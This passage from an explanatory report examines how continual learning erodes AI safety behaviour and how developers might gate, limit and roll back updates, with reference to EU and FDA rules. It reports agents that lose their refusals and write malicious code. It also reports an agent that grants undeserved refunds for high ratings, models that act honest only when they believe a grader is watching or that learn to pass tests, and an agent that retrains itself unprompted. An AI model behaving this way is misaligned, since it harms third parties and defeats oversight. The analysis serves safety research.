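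Plain facts are better kept in text than in a model's weights. Zweiger and colleagues chose passages that the model could fully understand when they were in its context, yet even the best version of SEAL answered only 55.6 per cent of questions once the passage was removed. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026) argue in *RADE*, for a different reason, that facts which change belong in documents that people can inspect and date. In their example, if a supplier's return policy changes every month, a company can replace one document each time. A model that holds the policy in its weights needs another edit, and each edit adds to the disturbance left by the earlier ones.

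## How learning in use can wear away safety training

Teaching a model something new can also unintentionally change its other behaviour, including which requests it refuses. Developers train language models to refuse some requests, such as writing malware, and usually do this safety training shortly before release. The essay *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* argues that safety measures currently have a "last-mover advantage", which learning in use eliminates. Every update made in use comes after the safety training and can overwrite part of it.

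### Why refusals change when nobody retrains them

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that a model's refusals depend on the same weights as its skills, and that nothing protects them from an update. Catastrophic forgetting can therefore affect refusals like any other previously learned ability.

Suppose each request has a key of two numbers, as the Space Needle did, and multiplying them by the weights −2 and 5.25 and adding the results gives the logarithm of the odds that the model refuses. A harmless coding request with the key (1, 0) gives −2, a 12 per cent chance of refusal. A request for malware with the key (0.6, 0.8) gives 3, a 95 per cent chance. The developer now trains the model to stop refusing the harmless request, which lowers the first weight to −6 and the chance of refusal to 0.2 per cent. Although no training example mentioned malware, the malware request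 now gives 0.6, and its chance of refusal falls to 65 per cent.

A real network has far more capacity to represent the two requests separately. But both ask for code in similar words, so their representations probably overlap, and rewarding good code doesn't correct the change.

### From pushback to fewer refusals

Training on users' reactions could weaken refusals more directly. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative imagines a coding assistant that refuses a request. The user replies that they are a security professional and need the code for a penetration test. Many people who write this are telling the truth. If the assistant gives in, the user is satisfied, and training on that satisfaction makes the assistant more likely to give in next time. Over thousands of conversations, the assistant needs less and less persuasion. The Initiative offers no measurements to support this prediction.

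Rewarding the system for user satisfaction would lower the threshold even if most of these users were lying. Suppose 95 of every 100 users who push back are honest and five want to attack somebody. Giving in satisfies all 100, and would do so even if 95 were attackers. The ratings miss the harm because the victims of an attack don't rate the conversation. Giving in can also do more harm than good when most users are honest. If helping an honest user does 1 unit of good and helping an attacker does 50 units of harm, the net value of giving in to everyone is 95 − 250 = −155. The proportion of attackers may also rise once attackers learn which claim works.

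The decline could be hard to notice at first. Suppose a policy gradient adjusts only the log-odds of refusing, and the reward for complying is always higher than the reward for refusing by the same amount. If r is the chance of refusal, the average update to the log-odds is proportional to −r(1 − r). As with Cursor Tab's rarely shown suggestions, the update is tiny while the model rarely complies. If the refusal rate takes 95 days to fall from 99 to 90 per cent, it takes only 13 more days to reach 50 per cent and another 13 to reach 10. A model that started at 99.9 per cent would take more than nine times as long to reach 50 per cent, so thorough safety training delays the decline.

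Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, measured this incentive by comparing what users did after a model refused a prompt with what they did after it answered a nearly identical one. Such pairs exist because a deployed model chooses its words partly at random. The comparison estimates the effect of the refusal itself, provided that nothing else about the conversations explains the difference. Kireyev had enough data for 13 combinations of a model and a group of users. In seven, a refusal lowered the share of users who sent another message by 3 to 17 percentage points, with the largest drop for the original GPT-4 of March 2023.

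The other six combinations showed no clear effect. For one, involving GPT-3.5, the estimate was positive but very uncertain, and Kireyev attributes it to persistent users who retried the request. A system rewarded for keeping people talking might learn to refuse those users more often, so whether training encourages or discourages refusals depends on which reaction the developer rewards. Users seem to vote against refusals more consistently. Kireyev cites a 2025 study by Pasch of about 50,000 votes on Chatbot Arena, where users compare answers from two models. A model's win rate fell from 36 to 8 per cent when it refused on ethical grounds, although the study did not adjust for differences between the prompts.

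Neither study trained a model on these reactions, so the claim that unpopular refusals lead to a lower threshold remains untested. Williams and colleagues came close to testing it with their simulated thumbs-up ratings, but they did not isolate the effect of users pushing back on a refusal.

### Updates to the weights

The evidence that unrelated training can weaken refusals is older and more direct. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) found that fine-tuning models such as Meta's Llama and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on common, harmless datasets weakened their safety behaviour, though less than harmful datasets did. In those cases a person chose the data and could have added safety examples. Developers have less control over the data when an agent generates its own training material.

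In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested several such agents. One method, Absolute-Zero, has a single model alternate between inventing programming tasks and solving them. After this training, every model they tested, with either 7 or 14 billion parameters, responded safely to standard collections of harmful requests less often than before. They also repeated the training on two of the 7-billion-parameter models for 200 steps, testing them every ten steps, and the rate of safe responses trended gradually downward. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model also responded safely less often after training on planning tasks generated by a language model.

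This training involved no users and no explicitly harmful material, so the results support the argument about shared weights but provide little evidence about rewards for user satisfaction. Some of the Absolute-Zero models also started as base models, which have been trained to predict text but not to act as assistants, so they had less safety training to lose. The Llama model had been trained as an assistant, so it is better evidence that safety training can wear away.

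A third system, SEAgent, operates a computer and builds its own curriculum from its recent failures. After training on this curriculum, the agent carried out harmful instructions it had previously refused and clicked on phishing websites it had previously avoided. The training rewarded it for finishing tasks, and it could not finish a task by refusing it.

In all these experiments, researchers set up the training. *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published in September 2026 by the AI security company Irregular, reports that agents assigned ordinary software maintenance can also retrain the model they run on without being told to.

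### Memory with the weights fixed

An agent can become less likely to refuse harmful requests even when its model's parameters do not change. Shao and colleagues gave three rounds of ordinary programming problems to a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder, a model with 480 billion parameters. The agent summarised its strategies, and the software put these summaries into the context of later tasks. The agent's refusal rate on a test made up of requests for malicious code fell from 99.4 to 54.4 per cent.

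The share of requests for which the agent produced harmful code rose less, from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent. In the remaining quarter of cases, the agent neither refused nor succeeded, so the drop in refusals overstates the immediate harm. However, a more capable agent might succeed in some of those cases.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, tested whether the stored experience itself was responsible. They let seven models collect experience from harmless tasks on the web or in a simulated household, then gave them harmful ones. Long contexts can affect a model's behaviour whatever they contain, so they also tested some of the models with extra instructions of the same length in place of the experience. The table gives the share of harmful web tasks that the agents carried out:

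| Model | Before learning | With stored experience | With extra instructions instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

The extra instructions had little effect, so length does not explain the increase. Retrieving more pieces of experience made GPT-4o less safe, although each piece was harmless by itself. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the experience describing how to proceed and finish a task, but almost never when to stop.

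They also read the cases in which stored experience had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. On the household tasks, between 18 and 39 per cent of these cases, depending on the model, arose mainly because the experience had corrected the format of the agent's output. The agent had already tried to follow the harmful instruction before then, but had failed. In these cases the agent had become more competent, while the rest fit lost caution better, and a test that counts only completed harm cannot tell the two apart.

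In the household tests, compliance with harmful requests rose sharply soon after the agents began adding to their memory and then stayed high. Safety declined further in longer runs of more than 800 steps. None of the seven models returned to its starting level.

### How one good rating can change an agent

An agent can also learn a bad shortcut from its memory. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of past actions and their ratings. In one medical case, where offering reassurance and deep breathing had earned good ratings, the agent offered them to a user who had been shot. Leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, followed the history against the interests of the user or the business in more than 60 per cent of cases. Without the history, no model acted against those interests in any case. Shao and colleagues wrote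 the histories to suggest the shortcut, so these results measure how easily a misleading memory sways a model, not how often such memories form by themselves.

They addressed that question with a simulated customer-service agent that built up memory over 100 conversations. Its behaviour stayed stable for the first 50. Within the next ten, it granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and began to treat refunds as the way to earn good ratings. Its safety then dropped sharply. They tested it on only ten questions at a time, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain. Still, the change was more sudden than the gradual decline during weight training, where a policy gradient averages over many records. A memory system can put a single vivid record straight into the next conversation.

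### Tools and workflows

An agent can also preserve a mistake in a program it writes for later use. Shao and colleagues had eight models create a tool for a harmless task, then gave them a similar task with a security risk, such as unpacking an archive that might contain a malicious file path. On average, 65.5 per cent of the second tasks ended unsafely, either because the tool was vulnerable or because the agent used a sound tool carelessly. The experiment shows that reused tools carry risks into later tasks, but because it included no comparison with agents that wrote a new program each time, it doesn't show that learning made the agents less careful.

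In another test, the agents examined popular software projects in which the researchers had hidden malicious code. The most cautious of six models refused to turn such a project into a tool only 7.3 per cent of the time. An explicit instruction to check for safety raised that rate to 69 per cent, so the model's failure to check explained much of the problem.

The workflow, the sequence of steps around the model, can also change how often a system refuses. Automatic optimisation for programming tasks replaced a single answer from Qwen2.5-72B with three attempts and a step that selected among them. The refusal rate for malicious code requests fell from 36.3 to 5.6 per cent, although the model's weights did not change. The selection step tended to prefer the most detailed answer, which is rarely a refusal. If the three attempts were independent and any compliant answer beat a refusal, the system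 would refuse only when all three attempts did, or 0.363³ = 4.8 per cent of the time. Repeated answers to the same request are not really independent, but this estimate is close enough to 5.6 per cent to suggest that selection alone could explain much of the fall.

### Poisoning through feedback

The agents that lost their refusals did so through ordinary experience, without anyone attacking them. A system that learns from its users can also learn from people who want it to misbehave.

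The best-known early case is Tay, a chatbot that imitated a 19-year-old American woman. Microsoft launched it on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and took it offline after about 16 hours because it was posting racist and other abusive messages. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack by some users.

How Tay learned is only partly known, although it is often cited as a system that learned to be abusive. At the launch, Fortune (2016) reported that Tay would record its conversations to tailor its speech to particular people. According to Walker (2016), one of its developers said that it got smarter the more people talked to it. Walker also describes a much simpler weakness, which was that Tay would post whatever followed when a user told it to "repeat after me". Fortune added that Microsoft apparently had no automated filter for specific terms. An article carried by Zeus News traced many of the worst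 of Tay's 96,000 or more tweets to copying, but said that some came unprompted. For example, when asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay replied that he had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler".

A remark like that could have come from the day's conversations or from the public data Microsoft had used to train Tay beforehand. None of these accounts establishes that users changed Tay's parameters during those 16 hours. Tay clearly shows that hostile users can exploit a system that reuses their words, but it is weak evidence that such users can corrupt a model's weights.

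The amount of hostile feedback an attacker needs depends largely on how much honest feedback covers the same subject. Suppose honest ratings favour refusing a certain request by 0.2 points on average, and each hostile rating favours complying by 1 point. If there are 10,000 honest ratings, the attacker needs more than 2,000 hostile ones to reverse the balance. If the subject is obscure and has only ten honest ratings, three hostile ones are enough. Honest ratings on other subjects, however many there are, help only indirectly, through the shared weights.

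Two of the available experiments suggest that a few ratings can be enough to change a model's behavior. In *LLM Hypnosis*, ratings from a single user changed what a model told other people. The simulated refund agent changed its behavior after one undeserved refund and one high rating, and a dishonest customer could easily supply such a rating. However, that agent learned through memory, so its result doesn't show how many ratings a weight update would take.

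### When safety behaviour survives

The contents of an agent's memory make a large difference to whether learning wears away its refusals. Zhao and colleagues added experience from 50 harmful tasks to their agents' memories. When the memories held only successfully completed harmful tasks, GPT-4o became steadily less safe. When they held refusals, or a mix of refusals and completed harmful tasks, harmful compliance rose much less. An agent that sometimes receives harmful requests, refuses them and remembers the refusals could therefore be safer than one that has only seen harmless requests.

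The remembered refusals also made GPT-4o less successful at harmless tasks. *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) measured this side effect by putting examples of refusals into the context before legitimate tasks. With 20 examples, Llama-3.3-70B wrongly refused 12.8 per cent of the tasks, up from 0.6 per cent without any. For Qwen3-30B, the rate rose only from zero to 0.8 per cent. The side effect therefore varies greatly between models, and a developer would have to measure it for each one.

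A reminder about how to use memory takes less effort but doesn't work as well. When Shao and colleagues told the Qwen3-Coder agent to treat its memories as references and decide independently, its refusal rate rose from 54.4 to 66.9 per cent, still far below the original 99.4 per cent.

Repairing the weights was harder. After Absolute-Zero training, a round of additional safety training raised one model's rate of safe responses from 59.5 to only 62.75 per cent, which did not restore its starting level. Such a repair also has to be repeated after every later update that might undo it. Shenfeld and colleagues found that training a model on its own attempts reduces forgetting, but this is not enough to preserve safety, since Absolute-Zero models learn this way and still became less safe.

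The o3 experiment by Højmark and colleagues showed the clearest improvement during continued training. The model became more honest, but only when it believed that its grader valued honesty.

A developer who trains on users' reactions would therefore need a judge that also counts harm to other people. In the pushback example, suppose complying earns 0.7 points more than refusing in user satisfaction, and five users in 100 are attackers. To make refusing the better choice, the judge has to subtract more than 14 points (0.7/0.05) for each answer that helps an attacker. If it detects only half of those answers, the penalty has to exceed 28 points. Each false alarm would carry the same large penalty, so the model could learn to refuse honest security professionals whose requests merely look dangerous.

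## Accepting, limiting and undoing an update

A better judge improves the lessons a system learns, but the developer still has to find out how each update affected the rest of the system. Thorough testing before the first release is not enough for this. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argues that an evaluation's results apply only to the version tested, so they go out of date as the system learns. Suppose a government institute tests whether a model could help somebody build a biological weapon. Its report would remain valid until the next release if the weights stayed fixed, but if the model learns from every conversation, people will soon be using a version the institute never tested.

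Version names and published descriptions also go out of date if a model keeps learning. A name such as GPT-4-0613 identifies one set of weights, and the developer can describe how that version behaves. A model that changes continuously has no obvious point at which it becomes a new version. If it causes harm, investigators may be unable to tell whether the original training or the later learning was responsible.

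### Four proposals and an objection

The Initiative proposes four remedies and acknowledges that none is fully developed. A drift bound would keep the deployed model within a measurable distance of the version that evaluators tested, and trigger a new evaluation if it moved further away. Update logs would record what the model learned in use, so that someone could later trace a change in its behaviour. Developers could also build models that keep the safety behaviour in stable parts and learn in separate parts. Under continuous certification, regulators would monitor the model in real time instead of approving it once.

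Logs are the easiest of these to introduce, although they may have to contain users' private conversations. Separating the parts is much harder because a model's refusals and skills share the same weights. An adapter is not separate enough, because it also affects whether the model refuses. A filter with its own frozen weights is more clearly separate, but a model can learn to get around it, as the model that persuaded users not to book did.

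Continuous certification requires constant testing, but the Initiative itself objects that a model that learns from all its conversations also learns from the tests, and may learn to pass them instead of learning to be safe. For example, it might learn to recognise evaluators' formal, systematic questions and become more cautious only when asked them. The o3 experiment makes this concern realistic, because o3 became more honest only when it believed its grader valued honesty.

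Even if a developer keeps test conversations out of the training data, the test results still influence which updates the developer keeps. Suppose a developer produces 20 candidate updates of equal quality, and their scores on a fixed test differ by chance with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. The highest-scoring update will be about 1.1 points above the average, and the developer will release it as an improvement. Abbas and colleagues recommend testing every update on both a persistent set of cases and a fresh one. The persistent set lets the developer compare versions, and the fresh set can show that an apparent gain was luck.

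The Initiative also suggests looking inside the model. If researchers had identified, say, 50 internal features that produce refusals, software could check after every batch of updates that these features still worked. This might detect damage before the model's answers changed. However, current methods for finding such features assume a fixed model, and no mature methods exist for tracking them through training. This check would also miss a change that left the 50 features intact but stopped them from affecting the answer.

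### A gate, step by step

A gate is a test that an updated version must pass before it replaces the one in use. Cursor's developers use one in each five-hour cycle. A fuller gate for a coding assistant might work like this:

1. The training software proposes an update and saves it as a new version, while the old version keeps serving users.
2. The developer runs both versions on the same fixed cases, including ordinary programming tasks and requests the assistant should refuse.
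3. If the results are good enough, the developer releases the new version to 1 per cent of users, chosen at random.
4. The developer compares these users with the rest, looking at complaints and damaged files as well as the measure that training rewarded.
5. The developer then gives the new version to everyone or restores the old one.

The trial with real users can reveal problems that the fixed cases don't cover, but a short trial can miss rare ones. Suppose the old version wrongly deletes a file in one session out of 10,000, and the new version does so in three. A trial of 5,000 sessions has a 22 per cent chance of containing no such deletion. Some effects also appear only after the trial ends. A programmer may keep a suggested edit for a month before discovering a bug in it, and by then a five-hour update cycle would have produced well over 100 further versions.

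### Comparing with a version that does not change

Which version the gate uses for comparison matters even more than the length of the trial. Suppose the gate accepts a new version if it scores no more than 0.5 points below the previous one. An update every five hours makes 144 updates in 30 days. If each loses the full 0.5 points, the total loss is 144 × 0.5 = 72 points, so a system that started with a 90 per cent pass rate would end at 18 per cent even though every update passed the gate. If the gate instead compares every version with the same reference version, the total permitted loss is 0.5 points, however many updates there are.

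A loss of 0.5 points is also difficult to measure. With 1,000 test cases and a pass rate of 90 per cent, the standard error of the score is

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000) = 0.0095, or about 0.95 points

which is almost twice the permitted loss. Running both versions on the same cases helps, because only the cases on which they differ add noise to the comparison. If they differ on 40 of the 1,000, the standard error of the difference is about 0.63 points. To bring it down to 0.25, so that a loss of 0.5 would stand out, the developer would need about 6,400 cases.

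Suppose each update lowers the true score by 0.1 points. With a standard error of 0.63, a gate that compares each version with the previous one rejects about 26 per cent of these updates, but it would also reject 21 per cent of harmless ones. It therefore gives almost no protection, and the accepted updates lower the score by about 11 points in a month. If the gate instead compares each version with a fixed reference, the small losses add up until they are large enough to measure. Once a version is 2 points worse than the reference and differs from it on 80 cases, the gate rejects it about 95 per cent of the time.

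The developer also has to decide what to do when the evidence is unclear. A gate that accepts an update unless the test shows harm will let through many updates that make the system slightly worse. A stricter gate would require 95 per cent confidence that the loss is below 0.5 points. With a standard error of 0.63, the new version would have to score at least 0.54 points higher than the reference to pass. This would block many good updates, so a developer who wants strict tests and frequent updates needs a large set of test cases.

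A fixed reference eventually goes out of date, for example when the team switches libraries and the correct answers to some test cases change. The developer then has to choose a new reference, and each replacement permits another loss. Replacing it every month could allow 6 points of loss in a year. Keeping the original version's results on the cases that are still valid would expose such a decline.

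An average score can also hide serious damage. A drop of half a percentage point is only five cases out of 1,000, but all five could be requests for malware that the assistant used to refuse. Abbas and colleagues propose limiting the probability of each severe kind of failure, and say that no gain elsewhere can make up for exceeding a limit. They add that the limits should hold for each affected group of people as well as on average. Even if a model refuses all 1,000 malware requests in a test, its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3 per cent at 95 per cent confidence.

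To detect changes that cancel out in the average, Abbas and colleagues define the drift between consecutive versions t and t + 1 as

D = probability that g_t(x) ≠ g_{t+1}(x)

where x is a request and g is the kind of outcome a version chooses, such as answering, declining or asking a person to decide. Suppose an update makes the assistant answer 20 requests it used to decline and decline 20 others it used to answer. Its refusal rate is unchanged, but D is 4 per cent on a test of 1,000 requests, and a person can inspect those 40. The measure misses an answer that has become wrong while remaining an answer, so Abbas and colleagues pair it with tests of correctness. Because it compares only neighbouring versions, it can also stay small while the system moves a long way. A developer can avoid this by calculating it against a fixed version too.

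### Limits on the size of an update

A gate examines an update after training. A developer can also restrict how far training moves the model, usually with a penalty on the distance between the new model's probabilities and those of a reference model. Training then maximises

average reward − β · KL, where KL = Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π_ref(y))

The number β sets the strength of the penalty, and π(y) and π_ref(y) are the probabilities that the new model and the reference give to answer y. Shenfeld and colleagues used the same divergence, with the two models in the opposite order, to predict forgetting. If training finds the best solution, it multiplies the reference probability of each answer by exp(r(y)/β), where r(y) is the reward, and rescales the results to add up to 1.

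Suppose the reference model refuses a request 99 per cent of the time, and complying earns 1 point more reward than refusing. If the penalty weight β is 1, the chance of complying rises from 1 per cent to 2.7 per cent and stays there, however long training continues. If β is 0.2, it rises to 60 per cent. The penalty therefore only limits the effect of a bad reward.

The reference has to stay fixed here too, because a moving reference limits the speed of change but not the total. If the developer makes each new version the reference for the next update, a β of 1 multiplies the odds of complying by about 2.7 with each update. The chance of complying reaches 60 per cent after five updates and 99.6 per cent after ten. At one update every five hours, ten updates would take just over two days.

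A limit on the average divergence can also leave rare requests unprotected. If the chance of complying with a malware request rises from 1 to 99 per cent, the divergence for that request is about 4.5. If one request in 10,000 is of this kind, the change adds only 0.00045 to the average, and a developer who allowed an average divergence of 0.01 would not notice it. Measuring the divergence separately on dangerous requests reveals such changes, but only for the dangers the developer has thought of.

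Another approach keeps the parameters themselves within a fixed region around their reference values. This worked for the feedback gain in Rohrs's controller because engineers could calculate that the loop became unstable at a gain of about 17. They usually can't calculate such a limit for a large network. In a single layer that multiplies keys by weights, moving the weights a distance of 0.5 can change the result for a key of length 10 by as much as 5. If the result is the log-odds of refusing, a change from 3 to −2 lowers the chance of refusal from 95 to 12 per cent. Further layers can amplify the change. Shenfeld and colleagues found that how far the weights had moved was a poor predictor of forgetting.

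Elastic Weight Consolidation, a method Abbas and colleagues mention, estimates how much each weight matters to earlier tasks and penalises changes to the important ones more heavily. The estimate covers only the tasks the developer includes, just as AlphaEdit protects only the facts the developer includes. Abbas and colleagues leave open whether the method suits modern language models.

None of these limits controls what happens outside the model. A small change in a hospital's alert threshold can affect who receives treatment, and so greatly alter the next training set. In Tsakalis's simulations, parameters that stayed within fixed bounds still produced a large burst in every cycle.

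### What rollback leaves behind

If a bad update passes the gate, the developer can roll the system back to an earlier version. This is simple for an adapter, because the software only has to reload the old file. It takes longer for a large service. OpenAI needed about 24 hours to restore the earlier GPT-4o. The developer also has to restore the standing instructions, stored memories and tools that went with the old weights. Otherwise the old model may read notes written by the bad version and repeat its mistakes.

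Rolling back an update does not reverse the actions the system has already taken. A customer keeps the undeserved refund, a deleted file may be gone, and a patient who missed treatment may have died. The developer therefore needs a separate way to limit actions that cannot be undone. Abbas and colleagues suggest letting an assistant draft an explanation of a refund while a separate check decides whether to issue the refund.

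The bad version's data also remain after a rollback unless the developer removes them. Suppose version 42 learned to grant refunds too easily, and customers gave it high ratings. The developer restores version 41 but trains version 43 on all the recent records, including those ratings, so the fault returns. An update log that labels each record with the version that produced it lets the developer exclude version 42's records. If version 42 ran for five hours, traffic is steady and the system trains on the last 30 days of data, this excludes less than 1 per cent of the records.

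A fault is much harder to undo when it is discovered late. If it goes unnoticed for ten days, 48 versions contain it, and they have produced a third of the data. The developer can't subtract the bad update from the latest weights, because it affected the actions and records from which every later update was calculated. Going back to version 41 is safer, but it also discards ten days of useful learning. The developer could retrain on the data behind that learning, after checking which of it depended on the fault.

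Some effects extend beyond the labelled records. Customers who have learned that complaints bring refunds will complain to the restored version too. Police patrols sent by a faulty model produce crime records that other software may use. The restored version then runs under different conditions from those in which the developer tested it, so it should go through the gate again.

### Fast notes and slow weights

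If a system keeps new lessons out of its weights at first, discovering a bad one late does less harm. Abbas and colleagues (2026) propose learning at two speeds. Recent facts, preferences and corrections go into an external memory, where a person can correct or delete each one. Only patterns that prove stable go into the weights. These updates are less frequent and include regression tests, which check that old abilities still work. A governance layer between the memory and the weights is a set of rules on what the system may store, where each item came from, who can retrieve it and when it expires.

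The proposal borrows from complementary learning systems, a theory of the brain in which one system quickly records individual experiences and another slowly extracts general knowledge. Slow learning also helps keep adaptive controllers stable. Abbas and colleagues did no experiments, so support for the arrangement comes from these arguments and from evidence about its separate parts.

A waiting period can remove many false lessons. Suppose 10 per cent of new notes are false, and in each week of use someone notices and deletes half of the false ones that remain. After four weeks, only about 0.7 per cent of the surviving notes are false. But waiting removes only the errors that someone can notice. The airline customers who thanked the agent for cancelling their flights, when the flights were still booked, would never have corrected its notes.

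A note can do harm even though someone can delete it. Stored notes alone made the Qwen3-Coder agent much less likely to refuse harmful requests. Memory therefore needs a gate too, though it can be a lighter one, because the developer can test the agent with and without a given note. Relying on notes between weight updates also means that the agent must wait for the next update to gain any skill that a note can't convey.

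### The European rules on systems that keep learning

The European Union's AI Act deals with learning in use mainly for "high-risk" systems. These include systems for certain purposes listed in Annex III, in areas such as recruitment, education and law enforcement. They also include safety-related AI in products covered by the laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices. An ordinary coding assistant would not normally count as high-risk.

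The main rule on feedback loops is Article 15(4), which the European Commission's *Article 15* gives in full. Developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn must "eliminate or reduce as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. They must also take suitable measures against any loops that remain. A clear example would be a recruitment system that learned from the careers of people it had selected. The article sets no numerical limit and prescribes no method, so a developer could use hold-out groups, recorded probabilities or fresh outside data.

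Paragraph 4 of the European Commission's *Article 43* requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements, after a "substantial modification". Changes that the provider determined in advance and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial. The European Commission's *Recital 128*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, adds that the assessment must have covered those changes. A provider could therefore declare at the first assessment that a system will retrain every month on data of the same kind, within stated limits on its performance.

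Much depends on how the provider writes that declaration. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, points out that providers can choose strategically how broadly to define the initial assessment. A broad definition lets more updates through without a new assessment, but CERRE concludes that learned changes must still stay within the limits of the original risk assessment. For most uses listed in Annex III, including recruitment, providers carry out the assessment without an outside body, so they have considerable freedom to set those limits. In June 2026, the Commission was still preparing its guidelines on substantial modification.

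Approving each system's updates separately can miss failures that arise between systems. CERRE describes a hypothetical hospital where one system estimates patients' risk before surgery, and another uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm afterwards. The provider of the first system retrains it on newer data, as its declared plan allows, and it becomes more accurate for elderly patients. But "high risk" now refers to a different mix of patients, so the alarm system may perform worse although nobody has changed it. The European Commission's *Recital 155* calls for monitoring after release to include interactions with other AI systems where relevant. Such monitoring could reveal this kind of failure only after it has begun.

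These rules have little practical effect yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 15. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to products under Annex I. The Omnibus neither changed nor postponed Article 43(4), but the assessment governed by that article checks a system against the postponed requirements.

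Systems already on the market on those dates come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Neither this provision nor the recital that explains it specifies when a long series of small learned changes becomes a significant design change. Comparing each version only with the previous one could miss such a change here too.

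### The American plan for changing a medical device

The United States already uses a similar arrangement for medical devices. A manufacturer normally needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. However, it can choose to submit a predetermined change control plan with its original application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without a new application for each (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

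The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan cover the changes, the methods for making them and their likely effects. For a hypothetical hospital system that warns of sepsis, the three parts might contain the following:

| Part of the plan | Example for a sepsis warning system |
|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Retrain every three months on new records from the same kinds of hospital, with the same inputs; detect at least 85% of sepsis cases and correctly raise no alert for at least 80% of other patients |
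| Modification protocol | How to collect the records, which patients to reserve for testing, which tests to run, and how to release or withdraw a version |
| Impact assessment | Benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together, including the risk that successful treatment makes dangerous signs look harmless, and how the protocol reduces those risks |

If a retrained version detected only 84 per cent of cases, the manufacturer could not release it under the plan, even if it was better in every other way. The FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar on an earlier version of the guidance, explains that a change must appear in the plan, follow its methods and meet its performance criteria. Otherwise the manufacturer has to work out whether it needs a new application, and usually it does.

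This kind of plan suits a device with one task and a few measurable outcomes. Writing one for a language model that learns from all its conversations would be much harder, because the developer can't list in advance everything the model might learn. The developer could specify the training method and the tests, but the plan wouldn't protect against a change that the tests did not measure.

The FDA also uses a fixed reference when a manufacturer seeks clearance for a new device by showing that it is substantially equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has changed under a plan, the manufacturer must compare the new device with the version the FDA originally authorised. A gradual decline under the plan therefore can't lower the standard for the new device. The standard could still slip over several generations, because each newly cleared device can serve as the comparison for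 the next.
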